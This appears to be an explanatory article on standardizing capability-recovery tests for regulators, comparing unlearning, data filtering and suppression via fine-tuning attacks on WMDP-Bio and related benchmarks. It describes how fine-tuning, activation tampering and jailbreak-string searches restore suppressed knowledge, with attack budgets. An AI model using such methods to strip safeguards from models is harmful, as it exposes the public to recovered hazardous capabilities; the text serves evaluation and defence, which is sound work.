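# Standardizing capability-recovery tests of AI models for regulatory use

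## What a capability-recovery test is

A capability-recovery test checks the claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. The tester trains the model further on relevant text, under rules set in advance, and records how much of the capability returns and how much training that took. Most of the research behind the test is on language models, the neural networks that run chatbots, and much of it uses dangerous biology knowledge as the test case.

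Developers and government institutes usually look for dangerous capabilities by asking a model questions and scoring the answers. Suppose a model does little better than guessing on questions about modifying viruses. It may never have learned the material in training. Or the developer may have suppressed the knowledge, so that it remains in the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, but some later treatment keeps it out of the answers. The score looks the same either way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, that two models with identical inputs and outputs can run on radically different computations.

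However many prompts a tester tries, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce, because nobody can search all possible prompts (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

A regulator needs to know which explanation holds because someone may later train the model further. If customers can use the model only through the developer's own interface and cannot retrain it, suppression may be enough protection. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the weights has the same effect, and some companies sell further training of their models as a service. Yet developers have not always tested how such changes affect their models. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported adversarial testing of Llama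 2 and Llama 3 did not include attempts to alter the models themselves, although Meta later released the weights of both.

### Fine-tuning, filtering and unlearning

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining, their first and longest training, starts from random weights and uses an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller collection chosen for a purpose. At each step, the training program feeds in a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted them) and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The model barely changes before the tokens run out if the rate is too low, and it can lose its general abilities if the rate is too high. Many testers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged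 and trains a small set of extra ones. This takes less memory.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their longest fine-tuning attacks ran for 10,000 steps and used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used in pretraining.

The same work is the standard example of data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous text from the training data before training. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of suspect terms and, in their stricter version, removed every document containing two or more of them, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection. The filtered models withstood those longest attacks, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

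In unlearning, a developer changes a trained model's weights so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer uses two collections of text: a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should keep.

Both approaches are usually tested on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced together with an unlearning method. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,520 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses scores 25 per cent on average. The question writers left out truly sensitive material and asked about related and precursor knowledge instead. WMDP-Bio is therefore a proxy benchmark, meaning that it tests harmless knowledge as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. The forget set for biology consists of the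 research papers the writers used to create the questions.

The unlearning method, CUT, combines two penalties. The first pushes the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on hazardous text towards the pattern associated with a prompt about being a novice in the subject. The second penalises any drift from the original model on harmless text. Li and colleagues had prepared general biology papers as the harmless text, but switched to Wikipedia articles, partly because the biology papers risked reteaching the unlearned material.

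### The early warning in the WMDP paper

CUT worked well by the usual tests. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Li and colleagues then tried to recover the missing answers from the internal activations of their unlearned models, but did barely better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of characters that break a model's defences. The search broke the defences of the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computation.

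In an appendix, the WMDP paper applies CUT to another open model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tunes it on cybersecurity text until the loss levels off. The model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP recovered, and the paper states that CUT does not stop anyone from restoring the knowledge in a model whose weights are public. The experiment is weak evidence because it covers only one model and tests cybersecurity but not biology, and the paper contradicts itself on whether the fine-tuning text came from the forget set or the retain set. It also did not fine-tune a model that had never learned the material, so it cannot show whether recovery took less training than learning from scratch.

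Later experiments gave much stronger evidence of the pattern. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering, meaning changes to the weights or activations. The figures below are WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack |
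|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU (credited to the WMDP paper) | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A regulator who tested only with prompt attacks would have confidently passed representation rerouting. Fine-tuning was among the most effective forms of tampering, and as few as 16 steps could undo leading methods. The model in the last row resisted attack partly because it could hardly write, as its fluency score fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Newer work shows the same problem. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that 400 examples of general instruction-following data raised the success rate of attacks on its own unlearned model to about 40 per cent, and concludes that its method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

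### A criterion for complete removal

If enough training can always restore a capability, recovery alone proves little. The important measure is how much effort recovery takes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what they call capability suppression: restoring the capability should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never developed it. If it takes far less, some of the capability was still there.

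The DeepMind criterion is more practical than stricter definitions because it requires a match in only one respect, the effort needed to recover the capability, which a tester can measure. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for methods whose result approximately matches a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Under that definition, the unlearned model must also lose any useful ability that depended on the forget set. A developer who wants to remove virology but keep good general biology may therefore not be attempting unlearning in this sense.

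Shah and colleagues see value in methods that fall short of the standard. They described complete removal as technically elusive, and they think that making a capability even somewhat harder to restore reduces risk, especially when the developer keeps the weights private. That is a fair argument for using suppression as a safeguard, but not for calling it removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating the two as interchangeable causes confusion about how unlearning can help with legal compliance.

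A model that never developed a skill can still be well prepared to learn it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models while withholding the training signal for one skill, how to respond to check. When they restored the signal, the models reached the required level with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that a network of the same size needed when trained from scratch, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting some preparatory steps. A skill that a model had never been trained on would therefore look like a hidden one if the model were compared with a network trained from scratch. The right comparison is a reference model of similar size and general training that never saw the hazardous data, such as a version of the candidate trained on filtered data.

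### The procedure

The test requires a reference model, an unfiltered baseline, and a candidate model that its developer says lacks the capability. The baseline is a comparable model trained on everything with nothing suppressed, and its score is the level that counts as full recovery, or parity. The rules also set the fine-tuning budget (the most tokens, steps, computation, money and staff time the tester may use), the recovery data on which the tester fine-tunes, and how the tester searches for the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, that produce the strongest attack.

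1. Score the unfiltered baseline on the proxy benchmark to fix the parity level.
2. Fine-tune the candidate on the recovery data, saving and scoring a copy at set intervals.
3. Repeat the run with other settings, as the search rule allows, and keep the strongest result at each interval.
4. Put the reference model through the same runs, with the same budget.
5. Read off each model's tokens to parity, and divide the candidate's figure by the reference model's to get the recovery ratio.

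The tester ends up with two recovery curves and a verdict. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) shows how to draw such a curve. In one experiment, models were retrained after an attempt to remove a bad behaviour, and copies were saved after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 12,000 examples, all from a single run of about 94 steps with 128 examples per batch. A single run takes less compute than a separate run for each point and keeps the points comparable. However, the learning rate followed a schedule planned for 12,000 examples, so the point at 500 may understate the most that an attacker with 500 examples could achieve.

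A recovery curve plots the model's score against the number of fine-tuning tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. If the capability is suppressed, the curve starts near 25 per cent, rises steeply almost at once and flattens at the baseline's level. If the capability is absent, the curve starts in the same place but stays low for a long stretch, then climbs slowly as the model learns the subject, and may not reach the baseline's level before the token budget runs out.

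Suppose the candidate needs 2 million training tokens to reach parity and the reference model needs 200 million, giving a recovery ratio of 0.01. Both initially scored at chance, so a question-and-answer test would have passed both, but the candidate regained the capability with a hundredth of the training that a model without it required. A ratio near 1 would have supported the developer's claim. If the budget had stopped at 50 million tokens, the reference model would not have reached parity, and the tester could say only that the ratio was below 0.04, which would still be strong evidence against the claim. If neither model had reached parity, there would be no ratio, and the tester would need a positive control, a model known to hide the capability, to show that the attack was strong enough to detect it.

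Researchers already calculate such figures. *DETER* (2026) counts the tokens of medical text that each model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss, and divides by the count for a filtered model of the same size. Models trained with its own method, which suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining, needed substantially more tokens than filtered models did, so the ratio can also exceed 1.

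The ratio does not show how much effort recovery takes in absolute terms, so a regulator should ask for both figures. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, a withheld skill took less effort to acquire the further a model's general training had progressed. A strong future candidate might therefore score a perfect 1 even though both it and its reference model reach parity in an afternoon.

### What a verdict leaves open

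A capability-recovery test measures whether knowledge is in a model's weights and how hard it is to restore. It does not measure whether the model would help someone do harm. Li and colleagues claim only that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge for malicious use. A high score does not make a model unsafe, they add, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of building a weapon. Multiple-choice questions also reward memorised facts and do not measure whether a model would give a user timely help. Shah and colleagues explain that researchers rely on proxies because nobody can ethically test whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help.

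There is some evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This supports using harmless questions to measure hazardous knowledge, but whether the scores predict performance in a laboratory remains untested.

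A candidate with a reassuring ratio of 1 could still be useful to someone who gives it papers containing the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked that knowledge, could use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool.

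## The reference model that never saw the hazardous data

Fine-tuning a model on virology papers teaches it virology, whatever it knew before. Suppose a candidate model scores 25 per cent before this fine-tuning attack and 60 per cent afterwards. The tester may have uncovered knowledge the candidate already had or supplied knowledge it lacked, and the second score would be the same either way.

Experiments on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories, show the problem clearly because it is practical to retrain these networks without the data in question. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compared classifiers that had gone through unlearning for one category with a model that had never trained on it. The model that had never seen the category at first labelled none of the category's pictures correctly. After an existing relearning attack, it labelled 39 to 86 per cent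 of them correctly, depending on which of ten categories was withheld, with an average of 70 per cent. After the same attack, a model that had seen the category and then gone through an unlearning method based on fine-tuning averaged only 59 per cent, so a tester who looked only at recovery would have suspected the model that had never seen the category.

A gentler attack can tell such models apart. *UnAct* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on five pictures of the removed category at each step, mixed with other pictures so that a model could not succeed by giving everything the same label. After five steps, a model treated with the paper's own unlearning method labelled 87.3 per cent of the removed category correctly, compared with 33.6 per cent for a model treated with a rival method. The model retrained without the category still scored zero. The retrained model also served as a check on the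 attack. With only one picture of the category per step, fine-tuning cut the retrained model's accuracy on everything else to as low as 4.4 per cent, and *UnAct* drew no conclusion from that version.

### Tokens to parity and the recovery ratio

The reference model turns this comparison into a number. Let s\* be the parity level and h a permitted combination of settings, such as learning rates. The tokens to parity of a model M are then:

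T(M) = the smallest n for which some permitted h brings M to s\* after n tokens

The recovery ratio is:

R = T(candidate) / T(reference)

Rathi and Radford (2026) used a similar method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, some on all the data and some with the medical text filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, until its loss matched that of the unfiltered baseline. For each model, they picked the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps.

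No search is guaranteed to find the best attack, so every measured T is an upper bound on the true value. Both models need the same search, because if a tester searches thoroughly for the best attack on the candidate but only casually on the reference model, the ratio comes out too low and the candidate looks worse than it is.

A ratio near 0 points to hidden knowledge. A ratio near 1 means the candidate has no head start now, but the tester can't tell from the ratio whether the developer kept the data out of training or removed the knowledge afterwards. A ratio above 1 means the candidate learns the subject more slowly than a model that was never trained on it. The developer may have deliberately made the candidate resistant to learning the subject, or the treatment may have damaged its ability to learn anything. The tester should therefore compare the two models' general abilities before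 giving credit for a high ratio.

Ratios make most sense on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 and 10 are equally far from 1. If the reference model reaches parity within the budget and the candidate does not, the tester knows only that R exceeds the budget divided by T(reference). For example, if the budget is 50 million tokens and the reference model needs 10 million, R is above 5.

The same treatment can give a ratio above or below 1, depending on what it removes. *UNO* (2025) fine-tuned its image-generation models for 50 steps on 20 examples of the removed category. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of that category than a model retrained without it, while on photographs of faces every unlearned model produced more. These were single runs, but they are reason enough not to accept a good ratio for biology in place of a test on chemistry.

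### Deep Ignorance

The largest public experiment with real reference models for language is *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered baseline on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in an "annealing" phase, a final stage of pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality material. Academic papers made up about 23 per cent of the annealing mix. The team chose the mix partly to raise the baseline's WMDP-Bio score, because a baseline that knew no biology would have left no level to measure recovery against. The baseline's final score was just over 50 per cent.

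The strong filter used only a blocklist of 6,178 suspect terms, and it also removed 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining text the same way, but in the annealing phase a small neural network reviewed each flagged document and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96 per cent were removed. The filtered models still trained on as many tokens as the baseline.

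| Model | Biothreat-related questions, four options shown (%) | Same subject, no options shown (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

The first two columns come from cleaned versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see the answer options. They lost little or nothing in general ability.

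For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the baseline, training small sets of extra weights to divert the network's activations on hazardous text from their usual pattern while preserving its activations on harmless text. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the activations during training to provoke the unwanted answers. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking looked about as good as filtering, scoring slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

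The longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues made two passes through the 24,453 papers of the WMDP-Bio forget set, a total of 305 million tokens. They ran it four times on each model, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The team did not calculate tokens to parity, but their filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. That gap corresponds to a recovery ratio below about 0.1 for circuit breaking, with a filtered model as the reference. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except an attack on the activations that the team scored by multiple choice.

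Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles with no particular connection to biology, soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. General encyclopaedia text could hardly have taught a model the answers to specialist questions about viruses, so this is strong evidence that the circuit-broken models already knew them.

Two attempts to improve on plain filtering had mixed results. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to prompts and activation attacks, but fine-tuning a model and also putting the relevant paper in its prompt defeated every combination of defences. The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with false biology, and mixed the result into the annealing phase. The false papers brought no convincing gain, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspected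 that the biology-like text had taught the models to exploit cues in the questions.

The evidence has limits that matter to a regulator. All the models were the same size and weak for that size. The baseline scored 52.8 per cent on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 72.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model only slightly larger. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a better attack might have brought the filtered models to parity sooner.

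### A model that relearns like the reference

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the developer must keep the data out of training from the start. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) described an alternative in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model on the unwanted text, then switched off part of the network. The model relearned the text at nearly the same pace as a model that had never seen it.

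The design splits the neurons in certain layers into a shared group, which is active for every document, and a larger pool of "sinks". Each source of text, which may be one article or a cluster of related documents, also activates its own fixed, randomly chosen set of sinks. The team's Wikipedia experiment used 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, with 100 sinks assigned to each of about six million articles.

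When only one article mentions a fact, the shared neurons get one useful correction from it and conflicting ones from millions of other articles. That article's sinks get the same useful correction with much less interference, so they learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, training no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it. The shared neurons do learn facts that recur in many articles. A developer can therefore remove what only one article taught by turning off that article's sinks.

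For the relearning test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter novels, and a reference model of the same size on the web text alone. With the novels' sinks off, the first model predicted the text of the novels no better than the reference did. They then fine-tuned both models on part of the novels and measured their loss on the rest, and the two loss curves nearly coincided. An ordinary model treated with negative preference optimization, a common unlearning method applied after training, lost the effect within 10 steps.

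The matching curves give a recovery ratio close to 1, even though the model's training data included the novels. That ratio should satisfy a regulator who cares about what the released weights can do. A regulator who needs to know what the model was trained on has to inspect the training records, because the ratio cannot establish that.

The form of the released model also matters. In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues turned off a source's sinks by activating those of the most similar other source. Anyone who holds the weights with the original sinks intact could turn them back on. They note that a developer can instead set those neurons permanently to zero, and a regulator should test that version if the developer plans to publish it. Hazardous knowledge is also harder to isolate than seven novels, since the developer has to define the sources before training begins, and a fact that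 appears in several of them will be stored in the shared neurons.

### Candidates that are harder to teach than the reference

In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi tested what happens when a developer filters out data on a subject and also pushes the model away from that subject during training, again using medicine as the test subject. They ranked the documents in a collection of educational web text by medical content and removed the most medical ones, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical quarter of the removed text in the opposite direction to normal training, called gradient ascent, to make the model worse at predicting that text.

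The table gives each model's tokens to parity on PubMed text, in millions. Token filtering, a technique from Rathi and Radford, blanks out individual medical words and keeps the rest of the document. RMU pushes the network's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. Here, Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the filtered model after training.

| Weights (millions) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Last column divided by document filtering |
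|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

Each figure averages three fine-tuning runs, but each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the researchers weakened the suppression for the largest size. The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set average about 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers of that length and 2.09 million is about 340.

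The result complicates the use of a filtered model as the yardstick, because a model that never saw the data is no longer the hardest kind to teach. Part of the gap may come from medical documents that the filter misses, since the suppression steps could counteract what the model learns from them. Token filtering, which also removes medical passages from otherwise harmless documents, roughly doubled the training needed to relearn the material at the largest model size. The suppressed model still needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered one, so such leaks do not seem to account for most of the gap.

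If a regulator used the suppressed model with 1,030 million weights as the reference and tested the model that was only filtered, the ratio would be 0.10 / 2.09, or about 0.05. An honest developer who had kept the medical text out would then seem to be hiding medical knowledge. The rules should therefore define the reference as a model trained without the hazardous data and without any treatment meant to hinder learning. Under that definition, a suppressed candidate can score 20 and a well-filtered one about 1, and both satisfy Google DeepMind's criterion that recovery should take about as much effort as learning afresh.

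A high ratio still does not prove that the hazardous data was absent. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression made relearning harder in a model with 113 million weights, even when they filtered nothing out. They suspect that a larger model might have room to keep the medical knowledge despite the suppression. If so, a large candidate model trained on unfiltered data could resist one kind of fine-tuning but recover the knowledge under another.

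A model's score before the attack does not predict how much fine-tuning is needed to recover the capability. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns errors into weight changes, keeps running averages of past corrections. When ordinary training and suppression shared those averages, the smallest model's medical loss rose 10.99 above the baseline's, compared with 0.47 when each kept its own. The two versions needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as filtering alone. The first version's large medical loss disappeared within a few steps, and its knowledge of biology had also been ruined.

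### Filters that leak and filters that take too much

Even a full-size reference model is only as good as the filter used on its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on labelled documents. It caught 98 per cent of the biothreat-related ones, but between 42 and 56 per cent of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test collection. With a 2 per cent miss rate, if one in a thousand of the roughly 410 million documents in their pretraining collection had been relevant, about 8,000 relevant documents would have got through.

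Models can learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from short quotations scattered through English documents. If the filter lets some hazardous data through, the reference model starts with some hazardous knowledge and reaches parity too soon. This lowers T(reference) and raises the ratio, so the candidate appears to have less hazardous knowledge than it does.

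Removing too much data causes the opposite error. A reference model that lost general biology along with the hazardous material has to learn both during the attack. This raises T(reference) and lowers the ratio, so a candidate that kept its general biology seems to retain hazardous knowledge. In *DETER*, the largest model with document filtering had a loss 0.44 above the baseline's on biology questions, but only 0.03 above it on other subjects. With token filtering, which was stricter, the differences were 1.01 and 0.12.

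The choice of reference model can change whether a candidate passes. In Rathi and Radford's results at 1.8 billion weights, a model treated with RMU needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to reach parity than a model trained with document filtering, 3 times fewer than a model that could read medical words in context but never trained to predict them, and 13 times fewer than a model for which a blank marker replaced those words. Its recovery ratio is therefore 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which of these three defensible references the tester picks. A rule requiring at least 0.5 would pass it against the first and fail it against the other two.

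The third reference is probably too strict for most purposes, because a model trained without any of a subject's vocabulary is further from ordinary ignorance than any developer's filter would leave it. Nobody has shown which of the other two is closer to the truth. A regulator could ask for two reference models, one trained with a lenient filter and one with a strict one, and treat the difference between the two ratios as the uncertainty in the result.

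### Substitutes for a full retraining

O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours for each training run, or roughly five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and their compute contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. A reference model costs as much as a second training run, which no developer is likely to pay for with its largest models.

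Which model a developer lacks depends on whether the claim rests on unlearning or data filtering. A developer who used unlearning already has the unfiltered baseline, which is the candidate before unlearning, and lacks only the reference model. A developer who filtered the data has no unfiltered baseline of the same size. In that case the candidate is already a model of the reference type, but the developer needs outside evidence that the filter worked. Several cheaper models could fill one gap or the other.

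The developer could train small models on the same data, with and without the hazardous text, apply its safeguard to them, measure the recovery ratio at several sizes and extrapolate to full size. The regular trends in Rathi and Radford's experiments make this approach attractive. They estimated how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as each filtered model. At their largest size, it would need about 30 times less to match document filtering and more than 7,000 times less to match token filtering, and both gaps grew steadily with size.

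Even regular trends are hard to extend to larger models. If a regulator extends a straight line on logarithmic axes through *DETER*'s ratios to a model with 100 billion weights, the predicted ratio is about 50 using the two smallest sizes, about 300 using the two largest, and about 2,300 using the first and third. These predictions at least point the same way. For RMU, the error could change a verdict, because its resistance falls with size faster than that of filtering, so small twins would make it look more resistant than it is at full size. The twins also have to be large enough to have the capability. Rathi and Radford found that even unfiltered models smaller than 1.8 billion weights did too poorly on medical exam questions to be useful, so they compared small models by loss alone.

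The reference model could be an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through training. Using one costs almost nothing because the copy already exists, but it has two faults that bias the test in opposite directions. Hazardous text is normally spread throughout the training data, so an early checkpoint has already learned some of it and would reach parity too quickly. The checkpoint has also had less general training, and Marosi and Antal's results with chess models suggest that this slows the learning of a new skill. A tester who saw only the final ratio could not tell which fault had the larger effect.

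The developer could remove the first fault by putting all the hazardous text in the last part of training. A checkpoint from just before then would be a true reference that never saw the hazardous text, though it would also lack the last stage of general training. The design in *Deep Ignorance*, which concentrates academic papers in the annealing phase, suits this approach, but the developer would still have to filter the earlier web text.

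The reference could be a distilled model, which is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has gone through unlearning and the training text is harmless, the new model may pick up the general abilities without the suppressed knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained this way matched one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, those experiments went only up to 500 million weights and 500 steps of fine-tuning. Also, if the developer distils the reference from the candidate, any hazardous knowledge in the candidate's outputs could pass into the reference, which would then reach parity early and make the candidate look better. Distilling the reference from another model would avoid this, but the reference would then have a different training history from the candidate.

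**Another developer's filtered model.** O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models for anyone to use. But a stronger candidate will probably learn from the same papers faster than a weak reference, and would score well below 1 even if it had never seen the subject. The two models may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the reference were a commercial model, the tester would not know what data had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues observe that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data, but that none explains precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. A developer might also use *DETER*-style suppression, which would distort the ratio by a large factor.

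A model with sinks could supply both comparisons from one training run, serving as the baseline with the relevant sinks on and as the reference with them off. Ghosal and colleagues make the same point about measuring the influence of any data source. In their Wikipedia experiments, though, some knowledge leaked into the shared neurons when the sinks of different articles overlapped more. The regulator would also be relying on the developer's own design for the reference, so it would want at least one small retrained model to check it against.

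Testers cannot take the token count for any of these models from a published experiment. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with a billion weights reached parity after 0.10 million tokens, whereas the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. The experiments differed in subject, model size, filter and learning rates. They also measured recovery differently, one by the loss on medical text and the other by answers to questions. The tester therefore has to run exactly the same attack on the reference as on the candidate.

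### Whether any reference is valid at the largest scale

These difficulties support a general objection that no valid reference exists for the most capable models. Nobody will train such a model twice, and every substitute differs from the candidate in size, general ability or data, each of which affects how fast a model learns. The largest models may also be able to work out much of a subject that was missing from their data. Ghosal and colleagues found that a small reference model, trained without a given article, still correctly answered questions about some facts that no other article stated, apparently by inferring them from related material. If a frontier model could reconstruct dangerous biology in the same way, even a perfect reference would reach parity quickly, and a ratio of 1 would provide little assurance of safety.

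The last point is correct, and it is the reason to report T(candidate) as well as the ratio. But it is an objection only to relying on the ratio alone, and does not show whether a tester can measure the ratio.

The first part of the objection depends on the size of the error. Suppose a tester believes the substitute's token count may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A measured ratio of 0.01 then means a true ratio between 0.001 and 0.1, and the candidate had a large head start either way. Much unlearning applied after training is weak enough to produce a ratio this low. Negative preference optimization, for instance, gave way within 10 steps in the Harry Potter experiment. But a measured ratio of 0.3 could mean anything from 0.03 to 3, so the tester could not give a verdict. RMU's ratios in Rathi and Radford's experiment, 0.08 to 0.67, fall into this range.

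A rough reference is therefore much better at catching a hidden capability than at confirming that one is absent. With the same tenfold uncertainty, a candidate would need a measured ratio of 10 for the tester to be sure that the true ratio was at least 1. A model whose training data was simply filtered should score about 1, so an honest developer could not use such a reference to prove that the capability was absent, while a developer who used suppression during pretraining might. The test would then, oddly, reward resistance to one style of attack over the absence of the knowledge. A developer who filtered would also need other evidence, such as the filter's error rates and small twins trained with the same filter.

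Some tests need no reference model. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning on WikiText, general text that could not plausibly have taught the missing biology, restored capability that circuit breaking had suppressed. A regulator could run this check on a model of any size. It detects only shallow suppression, so a model that passes might still recover quickly when fine-tuned on biology papers. But the check is inexpensive to run, and if the capability returns, the developer cannot blame the choice of reference model.

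## Setting the fine-tuning budget

The length of an attack alone can determine whether a model passes. In *DETER*, the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained on filtered text reached parity after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, and the version they also suppressed needed about 2 million. A tester would report that neither model recovered after 50,000 tokens, that only the first did after 500,000, and that both did after 5 million. Each report would be accurate, so if a rule requires only that the capability not return under fine-tuning, whoever picks the stopping point decides the outcome.

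### The range of published attacks

The attacks of Che and colleagues are at the short end of the range. They tried six kinds of tampering on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two disturbed the activations, one at the model's input and one deeper in the network. Another deleted the 15 per cent of weights that seemed to matter least. The other three were fine-tuning attacks: LoRA on encyclopaedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and training of all the weights on biology papers.

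Fine-tuning took very little computation. The paper counts forward passes, which process text, and backward passes, which calculate how to change the weights. Each fine-tuning attack needed 1 to 16 of both, while one automated search for a string of characters that would restore the knowledge needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes. The shortest attack was a single step on 64 passages of general biology, and it raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The main text gives 16 steps and 128 passages as the upper limit, but the appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 passages. No passage was longer than 512 tokens, so the longest run used at most about 410,000 tokens.

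The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 740 times as much text. They also collected the largest settings from ten earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks on language models. The table shows their attack and five of those ten, including those of Hu and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, Deeb and Roger, and Tamirisa and colleagues. The last column is the product of the two before it, and is an upper limit because the largest batch and the longest run may come from different experiments.

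| Attack | Different examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

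Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but may have processed only a twentieth as many examples, so ranking the two attacks by steps could put them in the wrong order. The figures can also greatly overstate how much training an attack needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some of these runs continued well after the attack had succeeded.

### What each unit hides

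The tester decides how much text goes into each step. Che and colleagues' single-step attack used up to 32,768 tokens. Another of their attacks took 16 steps, going through 64 passages twice in batches of eight, but used at most 65,536 tokens, only twice the single-step maximum.

Counting examples has a similar problem because their length varies. The 80,000 examples in the last row are pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues cut from 24,453 papers, whereas Che and colleagues' examples have at most 512 tokens. A limit of 10,000 examples would permit four times as much text under the first convention as under the second.

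The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much the units can differ, because the paper also documents the pretraining run in detail. The table compares the attack with that run. FLOP (floating-point operations) are the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

| Unit | One fine-tuning attack | Pretraining run | Attack as share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
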